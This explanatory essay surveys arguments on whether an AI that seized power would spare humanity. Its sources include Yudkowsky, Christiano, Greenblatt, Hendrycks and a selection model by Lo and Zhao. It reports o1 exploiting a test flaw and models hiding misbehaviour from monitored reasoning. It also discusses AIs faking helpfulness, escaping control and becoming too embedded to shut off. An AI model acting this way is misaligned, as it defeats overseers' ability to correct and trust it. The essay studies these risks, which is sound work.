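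Bardi gives no source for the estimate, and his comparison may be too favourable. Trees can't live above the treeline, but solar panels work in Germany, and an AI that had filled the deserts with them would still gain from installing more in Germany. It might also want the cloudy land for mines or nuclear power stations. Bardi expects the remaining people to be fewer and poorer than today, recycling the ruins of their own cities because AIs had taken the last good ore.

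### Whether an AI would spare Earth's sunlight

Yudkowsky argues in MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* that a superintelligent AI wouldn't leave Earth its sunlight just because it could easily do without it. He is responding to some enthusiasts for rapid AI development, who argue that such an AI would leave Earth alone because the solar system is so large. He imagines an AI that surrounds the Sun with solar collectors, a structure called a Dyson sphere. Earth receives only 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's light, so letting that light through would reduce the AI's energy supply by less than a billionth. The same share of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune would be $77, and Yudkowsky points out that Arnault won't give you $77 just because he can easily afford it.

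The physics of this argument is sound but simplified. The fraction is correct, because it is the area of a disc as wide as Earth divided by the area of a sphere centred on the Sun that reaches Earth. But a hole in the collectors would let out this little light only if it were close to Earth. If the collectors were as near the Sun as Mercury is, the hole would have to be about 850,000 kilometres across for the whole Sun to be visible from Earth. It would let out 30,000 times as much light as Earth receives, which is still only about 0.001 per cent of the Sun's output. The AI could avoid most of this loss by collecting all the light and shining some of it on Earth.

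The AI would also have to direct the collectors' waste heat away from Earth. The collectors would give off nearly all the energy they absorbed as infrared radiation, so without a hole to let sunlight through, Earth would receive about as much power as it does now, but in a form that crops can't use. With a hole, Earth would get the sunlight as well, roughly doubling the energy it absorbed. By Balbi and Lingam's formula, that would warm it by 54°C. Redirecting the heat might again take few resources, but the AI would have to do it deliberately.

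#### What the AI would have to want

The argument also assumes that the AI would want almost all of the Sun's energy and would care nothing for people. To support the first assumption, Yudkowsky points out that companies train AI on harder and harder problems, which rewards persistence. His example is OpenAI's 2024 model o1. In a computer security test, o1 was meant to break into a program to get a secret, but the program had failed to start. The model found a flaw in the test's own software, started a new copy of the program and made it print the secret. Yudkowsky adds that if an AI were satisfied with one solar panel in the woods, the company that built it would consider it a failure and build another AI.

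The o1 case is good evidence that training can produce an AI that works around obstacles, but weak evidence that an AI would seek unlimited energy, because the task ended once o1 had the secret. Some programs do no more than their goal requires. The developers of HexHex, a program trained only to win the board game Hex, found that it often didn't take the shortest route once a win was certain.

Yudkowsky's deeper argument is that an AI with a hundred different goals would want all of the Sun's energy if just one of those goals could always use a little more. Even a lazy AI might build a successor that wasn't lazy, to save itself work. Both ideas are plausible, but they concern minds nobody has built, so the behaviour of today's models can't show whether they are right.

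He presents the argument as a reply to one mistake, the belief that the size of the solar system would protect people from an AI that didn't care about them. The argument doesn't show that an AI wouldn't care. He writes that an AI that did care could keep everyone's bodies running on 800 gigawatts, a tiny part of the sunlight that falls on Earth, and that the size of the solar system would then hardly matter.

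Soares adds that an indifferent AI could use both the Sun and Earth. It could even burn living things for fuel, but this would supply little energy, because all the plants and animals on Earth contain about as much as the planet absorbs from the Sun in two days. Land and metals would probably be more useful to an AI.

### If the AI went to space first

Industry on Earth could harm people long before an AI finished a Dyson sphere. Commenting on Soares's post, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano calls climate damage from rapid industrialisation more important and more plausible than a Dyson sphere. He guesses that keeping Earth fit for people would delay an AI by roughly a month, so even slight concern for them might make it wait. An AI with no concern for people wouldn't wait, and one in a race with a rival might be unwilling to lose a month.

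People's prospects would be better if the AI grew mostly away from Earth. Bardi expects it to, because a solar panel in space receives 1,360 watts per square metre day and night, while the best sites on the ground average about 200. He thinks AIs would still mine some materials on Earth but would otherwise have little use for the planet.

However, a resource can be more abundant in space and still be cheaper to get on Earth. The asteroid belt contains far more metal than Australia's mines, but companies still dig in Australia. An AI would find it easier than people do to work in space, but its robots would also make it easier to dig on Earth.

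A huge project in space might not affect Earth's sunlight for decades. Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg, then at the University of Oxford, calculated in 2013 that machines could take Mercury apart and build a Dyson sphere from it in 31 years. Construction would speed up as each batch of collectors powered the next, so Earth's sunlight would barely change for the first 27 years and would mostly disappear in the last two or three. People might conclude during those 27 years that the project was harmless.

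Such dates deserve little confidence. Denain and Ho (2026) complain in *The missing half of AI futurism debates* that people have thought hard about how capable AI might become but very little about how difficult a Dyson sphere would be to build. They know of only one public example of the kind of study they want, Binder's work on solar power.

The first machines would have to come from Earth, so it matters how large the AI's industry grew before it left. If the industry ran on nuclear power and left after six doublings, the modest warming it had caused would fade once the machines stopped. After ten doublings, much of the planet would already be too hot for people. The heat would eventually give the AI its own reason to leave, because chips need cooling, but many chips can run at 80°C, so people would need it to leave much earlier.

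## Whether an AI that does not need people would keep them

A self-sufficient AI would not need people to survive, so it would have to want them for some other reason. They might do useful work or serve as a backup. The AI might also be curious about them, care about them a little, or worry about how others would judge its treatment of them. An AI that wanted people alive could move the industry that produces the most heat away from Earth early, or build less of it.

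### Whether people could trade

People who hope to trade with a powerful AI often hear that "we don't trade with ants". Grace (2023), in *We don't trade with ants*, argues that this misunderstands ants, which could do a lot of work worth trading for, such as cleaning the insides of pipes or carrying glue to cracks people can't reach.

She estimates that a million ants eat about two kilograms of food a day, which would cost $3 in sugar, or perhaps $5 with extra to tempt them away from foraging. A colony of meat ants can strip about 70 grams a day from a small carcass, which is probably more than the weight of crumbs on the floor of a small cafeteria. A human cleaner charges about $35 an hour.

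People can kill ants or dig up their nest, but they can't force them to do useful work such as cleaning a pipe. Grace thinks people don't hire ants because they can't tell the ants what they want done, and because ants may be unable to remember a promise. An AI could talk to people, and it wouldn't have to explain its most advanced ideas to make a deal. Even a simple deal, in which ants left the house in return for a plate of honey in the garden, would suit both sides.

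Commenters on the essay disagreed about who would pay in such a deal. If poisoning the ants would cost a householder $20, the ants could offer to leave for $1. One commenter thought the householder would call this extortion, but might well pay ants to leave an empty plot where they had lived for years. People were on Earth before AI, so their position is closer to the second case, provided the AI accepted that living somewhere first gives you a claim to it.

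Grace thinks people would be worse off than ants in one respect, because ants can do things that people can't, while people may eventually have no skill that AI lacks. She wonders whether an AI would trade with ants for longer than with people.

Another commenter listed four conditions for trade with ants: people could talk to them cheaply, the ants would keep their bargains, there were jobs they could do reliably, and no other technology could do those jobs for less, including a new breed of ant that ate less or accepted lower pay. The commenter expected people to fail the last condition for trade with an AI. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares makes the same point about cows. People keep them partly because nobody yet knows how to make anything more useful from the same materials, and he thinks the number of cows might collapse if laboratories learned to grow meat.

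Being able to talk can also make the weaker side easier to exploit. Dogs understand commands and rewards, yet people own them and keep the money from their work, as Lassie's trainer did. Slave owners could talk to the people they enslaved. People, unlike ants, can understand threats, so an AI could order them to work, whereas Grace's householder would have to pay the ants.

### Servants and gut bacteria

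The biophysicist Stock (2026), in *'We're the best servants anyone could dream of!'*, thinks people are too useful to discard. Many of the cleverest already work late into the night to build server farms, make chips and improve AI, and nobody has to force them. He adds that AI would have little reason to compete for Earth, because machines do best in a cold vacuum and water is bad for them. (A vacuum also makes it harder to get rid of heat.)

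However, the servants he imagines work for an AI that still needs them. It leaves rare-earth mining to people because the job is too messy for robots, whereas a self-sufficient AI could mine without people. Human labor is also cheap for an AI at the moment because other people pay the wages. If an AI controlled the economy, feeding and housing each miner would take resources it could use for something else.

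On the Effective Altruism Forum, TeddyW compares people living with a far superior AI to the bacteria in the human gut. You feed the bacteria, and they help you digest. They also produce chemicals that affect the immune system and perhaps your appetite. But they can make you ill, and then your only defence may be a broad-spectrum antibiotic, which kills harmless bacteria along with the harmful ones. TeddyW concludes that people should either avoid building such an AI or learn to fit in with its interests so that a troublesome minority doesn't provoke it into acting against everyone.

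A reader asked how people could make themselves indispensable to AI. TeddyW answered that they already are, and that the better question is how they might stop being so. That would happen if robots took over the work, so comparing people to gut bacteria fits today's AI better than a self-sufficient one. Humans evolved with their gut bacteria and can't easily replace them, but engineers could design an AI's factories to run without people inside.

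### People as a backup

An AI with no daily use for people might still keep some in case its machines failed. In *Living with AGI*, the pseudonymous essayist funnyfranco (2025) imagines people as caretakers who could repair the machines after a disaster. Engineers often install backups of different designs because two identical pumps can fail for the same reason. People could serve as such a backup, since a severe solar storm could damage power grids and satellites but leave people on the ground unharmed.

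But the AI could also put spare robots in a shielded vault. Humanoid robots cost about $24,000 on average today, so ten thousand would cost $240 million. Keeping ten thousand people at $15,000 each would cost $150 million every year, so the robots would be cheaper within two years if they could do the work and needed little upkeep. They also wouldn't depend on food deliveries, which the disaster could stop. funnyfranco accepts that an AI could probably build backups that work better than people, who would at most be an extra layer of protection.

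People would be most valuable if the fault were in the AI's own software, because every robot in the vault might share it. An AI could reduce this danger by storing older or differently designed systems, though it might not trust those systems any more than it trusted people.

A few thousand caretakers also could not run today's AI production stack if it takes tens of millions of workers. They might restart a power station and a data centre and leave the rest to the AI. Even for that they would need regular practice on working equipment, because much of the skill is tacit.

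funnyfranco expects the AI to keep the caretakers few, because a small population is easier to feed, watch and predict. It would limit how many children they had and bring them up to be content, which is more reliable than frightening them. The essay treats the limit on children as the likeliest cause of a revolt.

People who knew how to restart the AI's machines would also know how to damage them. Raising them never to question the AI might make them safer to keep, but it would also make them worse at improvising in an emergency the AI had not foreseen. If the benefit of keeping them was small, even a slight risk of sabotage could outweigh it. funnyfranco calls the whole argument weak and would not bet on it.

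### A very small amount of kindness

Christiano doesn't think people would have to be useful for an AI to keep them. By "kindness" he means being willing to use some of one's resources to help weaker beings get what they want. If sparing people takes almost none of an AI's resources, it needs almost no kindness to do so. In his comments on *But why would the AI kill us?*, he puts a trillionth of humanity's resources at about $100 a year, and says people would happily spend far more than that on many things, including respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist.

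Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, by Greenblatt, estimates that preserving Earth would probably take less than a billionth of the resources an AI could eventually reach. Keeping people only as digital copies of their brains might take a trillionth. For scale, a trillionth of the Sun's output alone is about 380 terawatts, which is 19 times what people use today but only 0.2 per cent of the sunlight that reaches Earth. That would be plenty to keep everyone in heated shelters with indoor farms, but not enough to keep the forests and oceans alive.

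#### Why an AI might have any

Christiano argues that most people are a little kind to other species, even though evolution had no such goal. AI companies train their systems to imitate people and reward them for acting kindly, which seems at least as likely to produce some kindness. An AI's preferences will probably be a messy mixture, and a messier mixture is more likely to include one that favours people. Training would be unlikely to remove such a slight concern, because acting on it would take so few resources.

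Humans are only one example, but he thinks one example is better evidence than a guess about all possible minds. He thinks the chance that an AI would care a little could be as low as 50 per cent, but not as low as 10 per cent.

One counterargument did impress him. People stopped evolving much once they became intelligent, so evolution never had time to remove their kindness, whereas companies keep training an AI as it gets smarter. He agrees that an AI trained for long enough on tasks where kindness was a serious handicap would eventually stop being kind.

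Others object that human kindness is a poor model. People spend some money on protecting animals and far more on eating them. Whole societies have treated outsiders as if their suffering didn't matter, and an AI that copied people might do the same. Christiano accepts that people kill cows to get something they want. He claims only that people wouldn't kill them for an arbitrarily small gain, and that an AI would gain very little by wiping people out.

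#### Whether it would be the right kind

Soares agrees that people might have an enjoyable future if an AI spent a trillionth of its resources on giving them what they want in precisely the right way, but he doubts it would choose the right way. The AI might simply grant wishes, which only the most careful people could use without ruining themselves. It would also have to decide whether satisfying a baby's preferences included letting the baby grow up.

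He doubts that even people are kind in Christiano's sense. He thinks people who met a young alien civilisation would want to teach it the meaning of friendship instead of giving it what it asked for. An AI might have an equally particular idea of how people should turn out.

Christiano replied that most people who tried to help another species, and found that it hated their help, would try something else. They could leave it alone without having a complete theory of what it would want after long reflection. This is a good answer to the fear that an AI would force people into a life they found as bad as death. It is less convincing about slow change, which was Soares's main concern, because people might agree to every step and end up as something they would have refused to become at the start.

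The exchange changed his view slightly, and he began to think there was at least a one in 1,000 chance that an AI with more or less random goals would keep existing people and change them in some direction it preferred. He also says in *But why would the AI kill us?* that he isn't arguing with high confidence against a small human future, perhaps on an asteroid turned into a computer.

Another participant thought that kindness to existing beings would not survive much reflection, even in people. Our ancestors cared about gods in the sky and spirits that made plants grow. Their descendants stopped caring because they no longer believed in them, not because they had become cruel. A far more intelligent AI might in the same way conclude that "what humans want" was a confused idea. But an AI that cared about people before it began changing itself would have a reason to avoid changes that would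 end that concern, just as you might refuse a pill that would make you stop loving your children.

#### When slight kindness would not be enough

Redwood Research lists several ways an AI could care slightly about people and still let them die. It might be impatient, or in a race with other AIs. It might also neglect to protect them. Human organisations are bad at carrying out small priorities that take few resources and are unrelated to their main work, though an AI might be better at this.

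Greenblatt estimates that if misaligned AIs took power, there is an 85 per cent chance that they would have at least a small motive to keep people alive, and about a 20 per cent chance that such a motive would fail for reasons like these. That leaves a chance of around 70 per cent that a small motive exists and is enough to protect people from the AIs' industry. Allowing for other dangers, he estimates that about half of the people alive would die, on average, with about a 25 per cent chance of human extinction. He calls these low-effort notes on a very speculative topic.

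A reader who agreed with the structure of his argument put the chance that an AI would care even slightly about people at no more than 10 to 15 per cent, and the chance that this concern came from training at 1 per cent. The reader reasoned that developers who could make an AI care about people, and keep caring as it became far more intelligent, would probably have prevented it from taking power. This assumes that developers either succeed or fail completely. Training might instead produce an AI with distorted versions of the values they intended, some of which still favoured keeping people alive.

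### Curiosity, and fear of being judged

Stock also suggests that an AI might want to know more about the species that made it. People collect antiques, re-enact old battles and protect rare species, though nothing obliges them to. An AI interested in how minds develop might value the only civilisation it could observe from the inside.

This interest might not last. DeepMind's AlphaGo learned the board game Go partly from records of human games, and Yamakawa cites this as an example of people's value to AI. A later version, AlphaGo Zero, learned entirely by playing against itself and beat the earlier program 100–0. An AI could also satisfy its curiosity with recordings or simulated people. A living society would keep producing things the AI had not yet seen, but a small one would do that too. Curiosity could also lead an AI to experiment on people, as scientists do on mice.

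Christiano proposes that an AI might also keep people in case it was being tested. A civilisation, human or alien, that kept control of its AI and became very powerful could simulate AIs that wrongly believed they had defeated their makers, and reward those that treated their makers well. An AI that had just taken power could not be certain it was outside such a simulation.

Even a small chance that it is being tested could give an AI reason to spare people. If it put that chance at one in 1,000 and expected a thousandth of the universe as the reward, sparing people would be worth a millionth of the universe to it. That is a thousand times the billionth that Redwood Research gives as a likely upper limit on the resources needed. The AI might also expect to meet aliens one day who would reward it for keeping people alive.

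Somebody would have to want to pay, though. The reader who disputed Greenblatt's estimates pointed out that even kind aliens would have to mind the loss of these particular people so much that a trillion happy beings elsewhere could not make up for it. Humans could pay only if they had kept control of their own AI somewhere, and the less likely that is, the less their offer is worth. Soares finds it plausible that an AI would save records of people's brains to sell to aliens, in which case it would not need to keep anyone alive in the meantime.

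### How many people, and on whose terms

These reasons would lead to very different lives. The table infers what each would probably preserve if it were the AI's only reason.

| Reason | How many people | How free | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Useful work | As many as the work required | Not very, if orders were cheaper than wages | Until machines did the work better |
| Backup | Perhaps a few thousand caretakers | Closely watched, with limits on having children | Until the AI trusted its other backups |
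| Slight kindness | Possibly everyone alive | Anything from self-government to life in a shelter | As long as the AI still cared |
| Curiosity | A sample, or only records | Free to behave naturally, or confined for experiments | Until the AI lost interest |
| Fear of judgement | As many as the judge seemed to require | As free as the judge seemed to require | Until the AI felt sure that nobody was judging it |

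How many people a kind AI kept could depend on whether it cared about individuals or the species. If it cared about the people already alive, it might let all eight billion live out their lives but feel no duty to let them have children. An AI that cared about the species, as conservationists often do, might maintain a population of a few thousand for a million years and take little interest in everyone else.

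#### Pets

A kept population might live very well. Many dogs get regular meals, medicine and a warm place to sleep, and some owners pay for animal psychiatrists and grieve for years when their dog dies. Few of these dogs do any work. funnyfranco describes a human version, a new Garden of Eden where people are safe, comfortable and content. It would probably feel like a golden age to those inside. In a conversation with ChatGPT at the end of the essay, funnyfranco expresses a wish to live there.

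The essay compares this to the philosopher Robert Nozick's thought experiment about a machine that could give you any experiences you liked for the rest of your life. Many people say they would refuse to plug in because they want to do things, not just feel as if they were doing them. In the garden, people's surroundings would be real, but the AI would have chosen what they were able to want.

Domestication makes this objection stronger. Wolves that hung around human camps could not have foreseen the English bulldog, whose flat face often makes it hard to breathe. Breeders bred dogs partly for obedience, so a bulldog's affection for its owner is poor evidence that domestication was good for wolves. Beekeepers similarly breed docile bees and replace their honey with sugar syrup. The biologist Thomas Seeley thinks nobody disputes that free-living bees have an easier life.

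People kept by an AI would depend on its will, much as pets depend on their owners. Even a good owner can lose interest, and a pet can't go to court over it. A pension or a share in a company at least gives its holder a legal claim, though the state might one day ignore it. Small children depend on adults just as heavily and can still be happy, but relatives, teachers and judges can step in when parents are cruel. If a single AI ran everything, nobody could step in to protect the people who depended on it.

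People might be better off living like animals in a nature reserve than like pets in a home. Wild animals in a reserve find their own food and choose their own mates, and rangers mostly leave them alone, but they also die of broken legs that a vet could mend. An AI that gave people a territory and stayed out of it would leave them their politics and families, along with their wars and diseases. If people could still run their own farms and power stations, they might not even be dependents.

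### Preparing for an AI that people cannot control

Yamakawa has proposed a field of research on how people could survive alongside a superintelligence they can't control. He calls it post-singularity symbiosis, where "singularity" means the point after which such an AI dominates the world. He assumes that superintelligence is likely to arrive, that it will try to preserve itself, and that people should keep as many of their present values as they can while adapting to it. He describes the work as a precaution that might prove unnecessary if governments halt AI development or somebody finds a way to control superintelligence.

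Part of the programme would study what such an AI might want. Researchers could simulate societies of AI systems to see whether they develop concern for other intelligent beings, and estimate when people would stop being useful to AI. Another part would try to influence what the AI wants. Yamakawa suggests, for instance, building an AI to interpret between people and the superintelligence, modelled on the human brain so that people would find it easier to understand. The rest would help people learn to live without jobs, pass on their cultures and spread power among many communities so that no single failure could ruin everyone.

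These are research topics with few results so far, and some of them conflict. One idea is to convince a superintelligence that people have ways to switch it off, even if they don't. Yamakawa warns that this could destroy trust between people and the AI, and a superintelligence might well see through the bluff.

Influencing the AI may also be too difficult. Soares thinks that making an AI care about people even a tiny bit, in a way that lasts, is almost as hard as aligning it completely. If so, people who had failed to control a superintelligence would probably fail at this too, but a crude influence might be enough if Christiano is right.

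## Whether being needed protects people: what natural selection would favour

Suppose developers managed to give an AI some slight concern for people. Later AIs would share that concern only if companies, or the AIs themselves, kept copying the versions that had it. Natural selection could therefore change what AI systems are like even if none of them wanted to reproduce, just as it changes bacteria.

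The biologist Richard Lewontin listed three conditions for natural selection: individuals differ, later ones resemble earlier ones, and some kinds spread faster than others. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that AI will meet all three. Companies train many different models and build new ones from the designs, data and weights of old ones. The models compete for customers and computing power, and when a model earns more money, its company can buy more chips to run more copies of it. Web browsers have already evolved similarly. Internet Explorer lost its users as more sites stopped working in it, and Microsoft built its next browser on the same technology as its rival, Chrome.

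### Cutting costly ties

Hendrycks, who works at the Center for AI Safety, expects competition to favour AI that needs little from people. A firm that lets an AI run an advertising campaign unsupervised can work faster than a rival that checks every step. An AI told not to get caught breaking the law has more options than one told never to break it. If two AIs are equally good but one is so embedded in a company's operations that nobody dares to switch it off, that one is more likely to survive. He calls such traits selfish because they help the AI's design spread while leaving people worse off, whether or not the AI intends any harm.

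He also doubts that anything that makes animals cooperate would protect people. Animals return favours only while each side has something to offer, and people might eventually have as little to offer AI as ravens have to offer people. Animals help their relatives, but people are more closely related to cows than to any AI. Cooperative groups can beat selfish ones, but a group of AIs would gain nothing by including people who were worse at everything. He writes that a jury may judge better than a single expert, but not if half the jurors are incapable of judging.

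However, we can predict little about what will evolve from the fact that AIs meet Lewontin's conditions. Dogs meet them too, and dogs became friendly because people chose which ones to feed and breed. As long as people choose which AIs to run, selection will favour whatever people prefer, which could be honest help or skilful flattery. Hendrycks's argument is much stronger if AIs later design their successors and decide how many copies to run. He accepts that the conditions show only that selection will occur, and that its strength depends on how fast AIs change and how fiercely their makers compete.

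One of his proposals is to make AI's spread depend heavily on people, for example by programming AIs so that they can't work properly unless people are doing well. He compares this to coral, which shelters algae and receives up to 90 per cent of the organic matter they produce. He doubts the arrangement would last, because if AIs could do most things more efficiently without people, any version that lost the requirement would have an advantage. He thinks it might still help for a while, until relations between people and AI settled down.

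### Why dependence is not enough

Two AI lineages might both rely on people to repair their data centres. Suppose one puts a tenth of its resources into public health, while the other puts everything into copying itself. Healthier people can do more repairs, but if they divide that work equally between the lineages, both benefit and the first has fewer resources left for copying itself. Lo and Zhao prove that in their model, selection would then favour giving people no help at all, however badly the AIs needed them.

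That is a serious problem for Butler's conjecture, but the result changes if people favour the systems that have helped them. To show how, Lo and Zhao divide AI into instances, each a fixed amount of computing power that can run one copy of a standard model. A lineage is a set of instances that share a policy, such as a family of models. A generation is one cycle of training and deployment, lasting between three months and a year. In each generation, every instance either helps people or works only on copying itself. Now and then a shared failure, such as a flaw in the weights or a break in the power supply, hits every instance at once. The model uses these quantities:

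- **f** is the share of a lineage's instances that help people.
- **p** is the chance of a shared failure in each generation.
- **m** is the number of instances that each self-copying instance leaves after a normal generation.
- **c** is the fraction of that number that an instance gives up by helping.
- **s** is people's accuracy after a failure. They restore a helpful instance with probability s and a self-copying one with probability 1 − s, so 0.5 means they don't discriminate and 1 means they never make a mistake.
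- **h_H** is the number of instances that people's restoration adds for each instance they restore.
- **h_A** is the number that the lineage can restore for itself, per instance.

In a normal generation, the lineage multiplies by m(1 − cf). In a failure, it multiplies by h_A + h_H[(1 − s) + (2s − 1)f]. Since growth compounds, its long-run rate is the average of the logarithms of these two factors:

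g = p log(h_A + h_H[(1 − s) + (2s − 1)f]) + (1 − p) log(m(1 − cf))

The lineage with the highest g eventually outnumbers all the others. A lineage whose size is multiplied by zero even once goes extinct, however fast it grew before.

The table uses values from one of Lo and Zhao's examples. A failure happens once every 20 generations on average, helping carries a 10 per cent penalty, m is 2, and h_H is 1. People never make mistakes, and the AI can't restore itself. Each lineage starts with one instance and goes through 19 normal generations and one failure.

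| Share that helps | Normal generation | Failure | Instances after 20 generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | × 2 | × 0 | 0 |
| 10% | × 1.98 | × 0.1 | 43,000 |
| 50% | × 1.9 | × 0.5 | 99,000 |
| 100% | × 1.8 | × 1 | 71,000 |

If the failure comes last, the pure self-copier reaches 524,000 instances before losing them all. The mixture still does better in less extreme cases. If every lineage could restore a tenth of its instances by itself, the pure self-copier would end with about 52,000 and a lineage in which 40 per cent of instances helped would end with about 121,000. Helping slows a lineage's growth most of the time but protects it from ruin when a failure comes.

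### How accurate people must be, and how dependent AI must stay

The share of helpers that selection favours is

f* = p/c − (1 − p)[(1 − s) + h_A/h_H]/(2s − 1)

or zero if this is negative, and one if it is above one. The first term is the value of the insurance. The second is the protection a lineage gets without paying for it, either because people restore self-copying instances by mistake or because the lineage restores itself.

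The next table gives the resulting limits when helping lowers the helper's fitness by 10 per cent. The accuracy column applies when AI can't restore itself at all, and the last column applies when people never make mistakes.

| Shared failures | Largest share that helps | Accuracy people must exceed | Self-restoration that ends helping (as a share of people's) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 generation in 20 | 50% | 74% | 53% |
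| 1 in 50 | 20% | 86% | 20% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 99% | 1% |

AI could therefore stop helping well before it was as good as people at repairs. Engineers are right to try to make shared failures rare, but the table also implies that the rarer these failures are, the less an AI lineage gains by earning people's goodwill.

Copies of one model may also all behave alike, which would prevent a lineage from mixing helpers and self-copiers. Lo and Zhao show that selection would then favour either complete helpfulness or none. In the first row of the table, helping would end once self-restoration reached about 16 per cent of people's capacity, instead of 53 per cent.

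People could avoid these limits by rewarding help in normal times too. If they recognised helpful instances 90 per cent of the time, a bonus worth 12.5 per cent of an instance's normal growth would just offset the 10 per cent of growth lost by helping, after allowing for bonuses given by mistake. Selection would then favour helping by every instance, even if failures were rare and AI could repair itself. This is closer to how companies sell AI today, since customers pay for systems they find useful, but what customers want may not be what keeps people alive and well. If AI industry grew a thousandfold, the bonuses would have to grow as much, so people could keep providing them only if they owned part of that industry or could tax it.

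### How the incentive could disappear

An AI lineage could use resources for its own repair robots and spare parts instead of for people. Lo and Zhao compare how much restoration each use yields after a failure. With 95 per cent accuracy, h_H of 1 and a 10 per cent loss of growth from helping, each unit of growth given up to help people yields nine units of restoration. The lineage would keep helping if self-repair yielded eight units, but selection would favour no help at all if it yielded ten. The change would be abrupt, so there might be no gradual decline in helpfulness to warn people.

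Helping could also stop without any improvement in technology. If a fixed number of engineers had to serve a growing number of AI instances, each instance would get less of their time. Suppose people never make mistakes, failures come once in 20 generations, and AI can at first restore itself a tenth as well as people can. Once the AI population had grown a little over fivefold, its own repairs would be worth more than half of what people could offer each instance, and selection would no longer favour helping. Failures might make helping worthwhile again by shrinking the AI population, but only temporarily if that population could keep growing on average without people.

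Lo and Zhao call this dilution. It applies to electricians better than to programmers, since an electrician can repair only one transformer at a time, while one software patch can fix every copy of a model. Later in the paper, they assume that restoration works like a patch and doesn't run short as AI multiplies.

People might also stop judging which AIs deserve help. Checking an AI's behaviour takes work, but everyone benefits if AI becomes more helpful, including people who never check. In the model, people who check have fewer descendants than people who don't, and the checkers eventually die out if everyone shares the benefits equally. If checkers keep some of the benefit for themselves, checking can spread, but only once enough people already check or AI's influence is growing quickly enough.

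This is the least convincing part of the model as a forecast, because people don't genetically inherit a habit of auditing software. They use taxes to pay inspectors to check restaurant kitchens, which solves a very similar problem. A government could pay AI inspectors the same way, though companies would have reason to lobby against the inspections.

An appendix applies the same reasoning to people's ability to manage without AI. If having that ability reduces a person's reproductive success by 30 per cent, and AI fails badly in one human generation out of ten, selection favours a population in which a third of people have it. If failures become ten times rarer, that share falls to about 3 per cent. The 30 per cent figure is hypothetical, but many people have given up skills because keeping them takes effort and they are rarely needed. For example, few drivers practise navigating with a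 paper map in case their phone stops working.

### Enough help to persist, too little to survive

An AI population might go on helping people without helping enough to keep them alive. In the model, people's growth rate is

γ + Λ[fβ₊ − (1 − f)β₋]

where γ is their growth rate without AI, β₊ is the benefit of helpful activity and β₋ is the harm done by self-copying activity. Λ measures AI's influence, which rises as AI becomes more abundant relative to people. If that influence has no upper limit, people survive only if the helping share stays above β₋/(β₊ + β₋).

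If self-copying does people half as much harm as helping does them good, at least a third of AI instances would have to help for people to survive. But when failures come once in 50 generations and helping puts an instance at a 10 per cent disadvantage, selection favours helping in at most a fifth of them. If the AI population could outgrow people without human assistance, people would eventually die out even with up to a fifth of instances still helping them.

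Lo and Zhao assume that self-copying does harm instead of deriving the harm from, say, the land or heat that AI industry would use. If self-copying did no harm, any amount of help would be enough. They tried 400,000 random combinations of values, assuming that AI couldn't restore itself and that people paid no bonuses, and selection favoured sufficient help in only 2.4 per cent of them. A bonus of 20 per cent raised the share to 36 per cent, and more favourable ranges for four of the quantities together raised it to 99.7 per cent. They warn that these percentages are not probabilities, since nobody has measured most of the quantities, such as how often failures of this kind occur.

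Luck could also decide the outcome. In one set of simulations, a larger human population could restore more AI, which made helping people more valuable, and more help made the human population grow. The same feedback could run in reverse. In 1,000 runs from identical starting conditions, people came out ahead within ten human generations 52 per cent of the time. In one successful run, five shared failures in the first human generation held AI back while the human population grew. In one unsuccessful run, only one early failure occurred, and AI's influence grew too fast for people to catch up.

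### An AI that cannot restore itself

In their most reassuring result, Lo and Zhao prove that, with probability one, an AI that can't recover from a shared failure without people can't drive human numbers towards zero. As people become fewer, they can restore less of the AI population, so each failure removes more of it. AI's harmful influence then shrinks, and people recover. In a simulation where only a fifth of AI instances helped people, too few to sustain them, the human population fell, the AI population collapsed, and people became numerous again before AI began to regrow.

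This comes closer to Butler's conjecture than anything else in the model, but it doesn't need machines to be kind. It requires:

- AI that can't restore itself even slightly
- human repair capacity that falls to zero as the population does
- shared failures that keep happening
- a limit on how much harm AI can do to human growth

The second and third could easily hold. The first is much stricter than saying that AI isn't yet self-sufficient, because an AI might be able to restart a few data centres long before it could make chips.

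The proof also allows human numbers to fall very low before they recover. In the mathematics, a population can recover from any number above zero, but real survivors could be too few and scattered to ever meet. The proof does not cover a single disaster that kills everyone before the next failure reaches the AI.

In another respect, the model understates how much today's AI depends on people. In the model, people affect AI's growth only when they repair failures or provide bonuses, so in normal generations AI multiplies just as fast with no people as with eight billion. Real AI needs miners, line crews and chip engineers all the time. If the model included their work, a falling human population would slow AI's growth even without a failure, which should strengthen the protection people get from being needed. It still wouldn't give any one lineage an advantage from helping people, because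 its rivals would benefit from the same workers.

### Penalties and rules

People can also refuse to deploy AI systems that behave badly. Lo and Zhao model this as a penalty that reduces how many copies a system can make. In their example, helping reduces that number by 10 per cent, faking helpfulness by 15 per cent and escaping human control by 20 per cent. Inspectors misjudge one system in ten. Under these assumptions, honest helpers grow fastest only if the penalty is between 12 and 56 per cent.

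A weaker penalty doesn't deter self-copying, while a stronger one hurts honest systems that inspectors misjudge and makes faking more attractive. At a penalty of 90 per cent, honest helpers keep 82 per cent of the growth they would have had if they neither helped nor risked a penalty, while fakers keep 85 per cent. More accurate inspectors would widen the range of safe penalties. Lo and Zhao mention a related result from training. When researchers strongly penalised reasoning models for misbehaviour that showed in their written reasoning, the models learned to hide it.

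AIs might not stay helpful after people lost control of them. Suppose AIs had become helpful under such rules, but people then lost the power to enforce the rules and stopped favouring helpful systems. If helping reduced an AI's copies by 5 per cent per generation, and 50 AI generations passed in one human generation (about 25 to 30 years), the ratio of fully helpful AIs to self-copiers would fall to about 8 per cent of its initial value in that time.

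Chakraborty (2026), in *A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human–AI Coexistence*, reaches a similar view of rules from a different model. It represents people and AI as two populations, subject to governance, that supply each other's needs and sometimes conflict. In the simulations, moderate governance produces lasting mutualism with almost no domination. With too little, one side can dominate, and with too much, development stalls or both sides get stuck with small benefits. The result is less informative than it sounds, because Chakraborty builds governance into the equations as a stabilising force. Lo and Zhao set a harder test by asking whether the people and AIs who keep a good relationship going would do better than those who don't.

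### Merging, as mitochondria did

People and AI might also merge, as mitochondria and their host cells did. Mitochondria, which supply most of a cell's usable energy, descend from free-living bacteria that moved into another cell more than a billion years ago. Most of their genes have since moved to the cell's nucleus or disappeared, and they can no longer live alone. Natural selection largely favours mitochondria that help the cell reproduce, because they reach the next generation only if it does.

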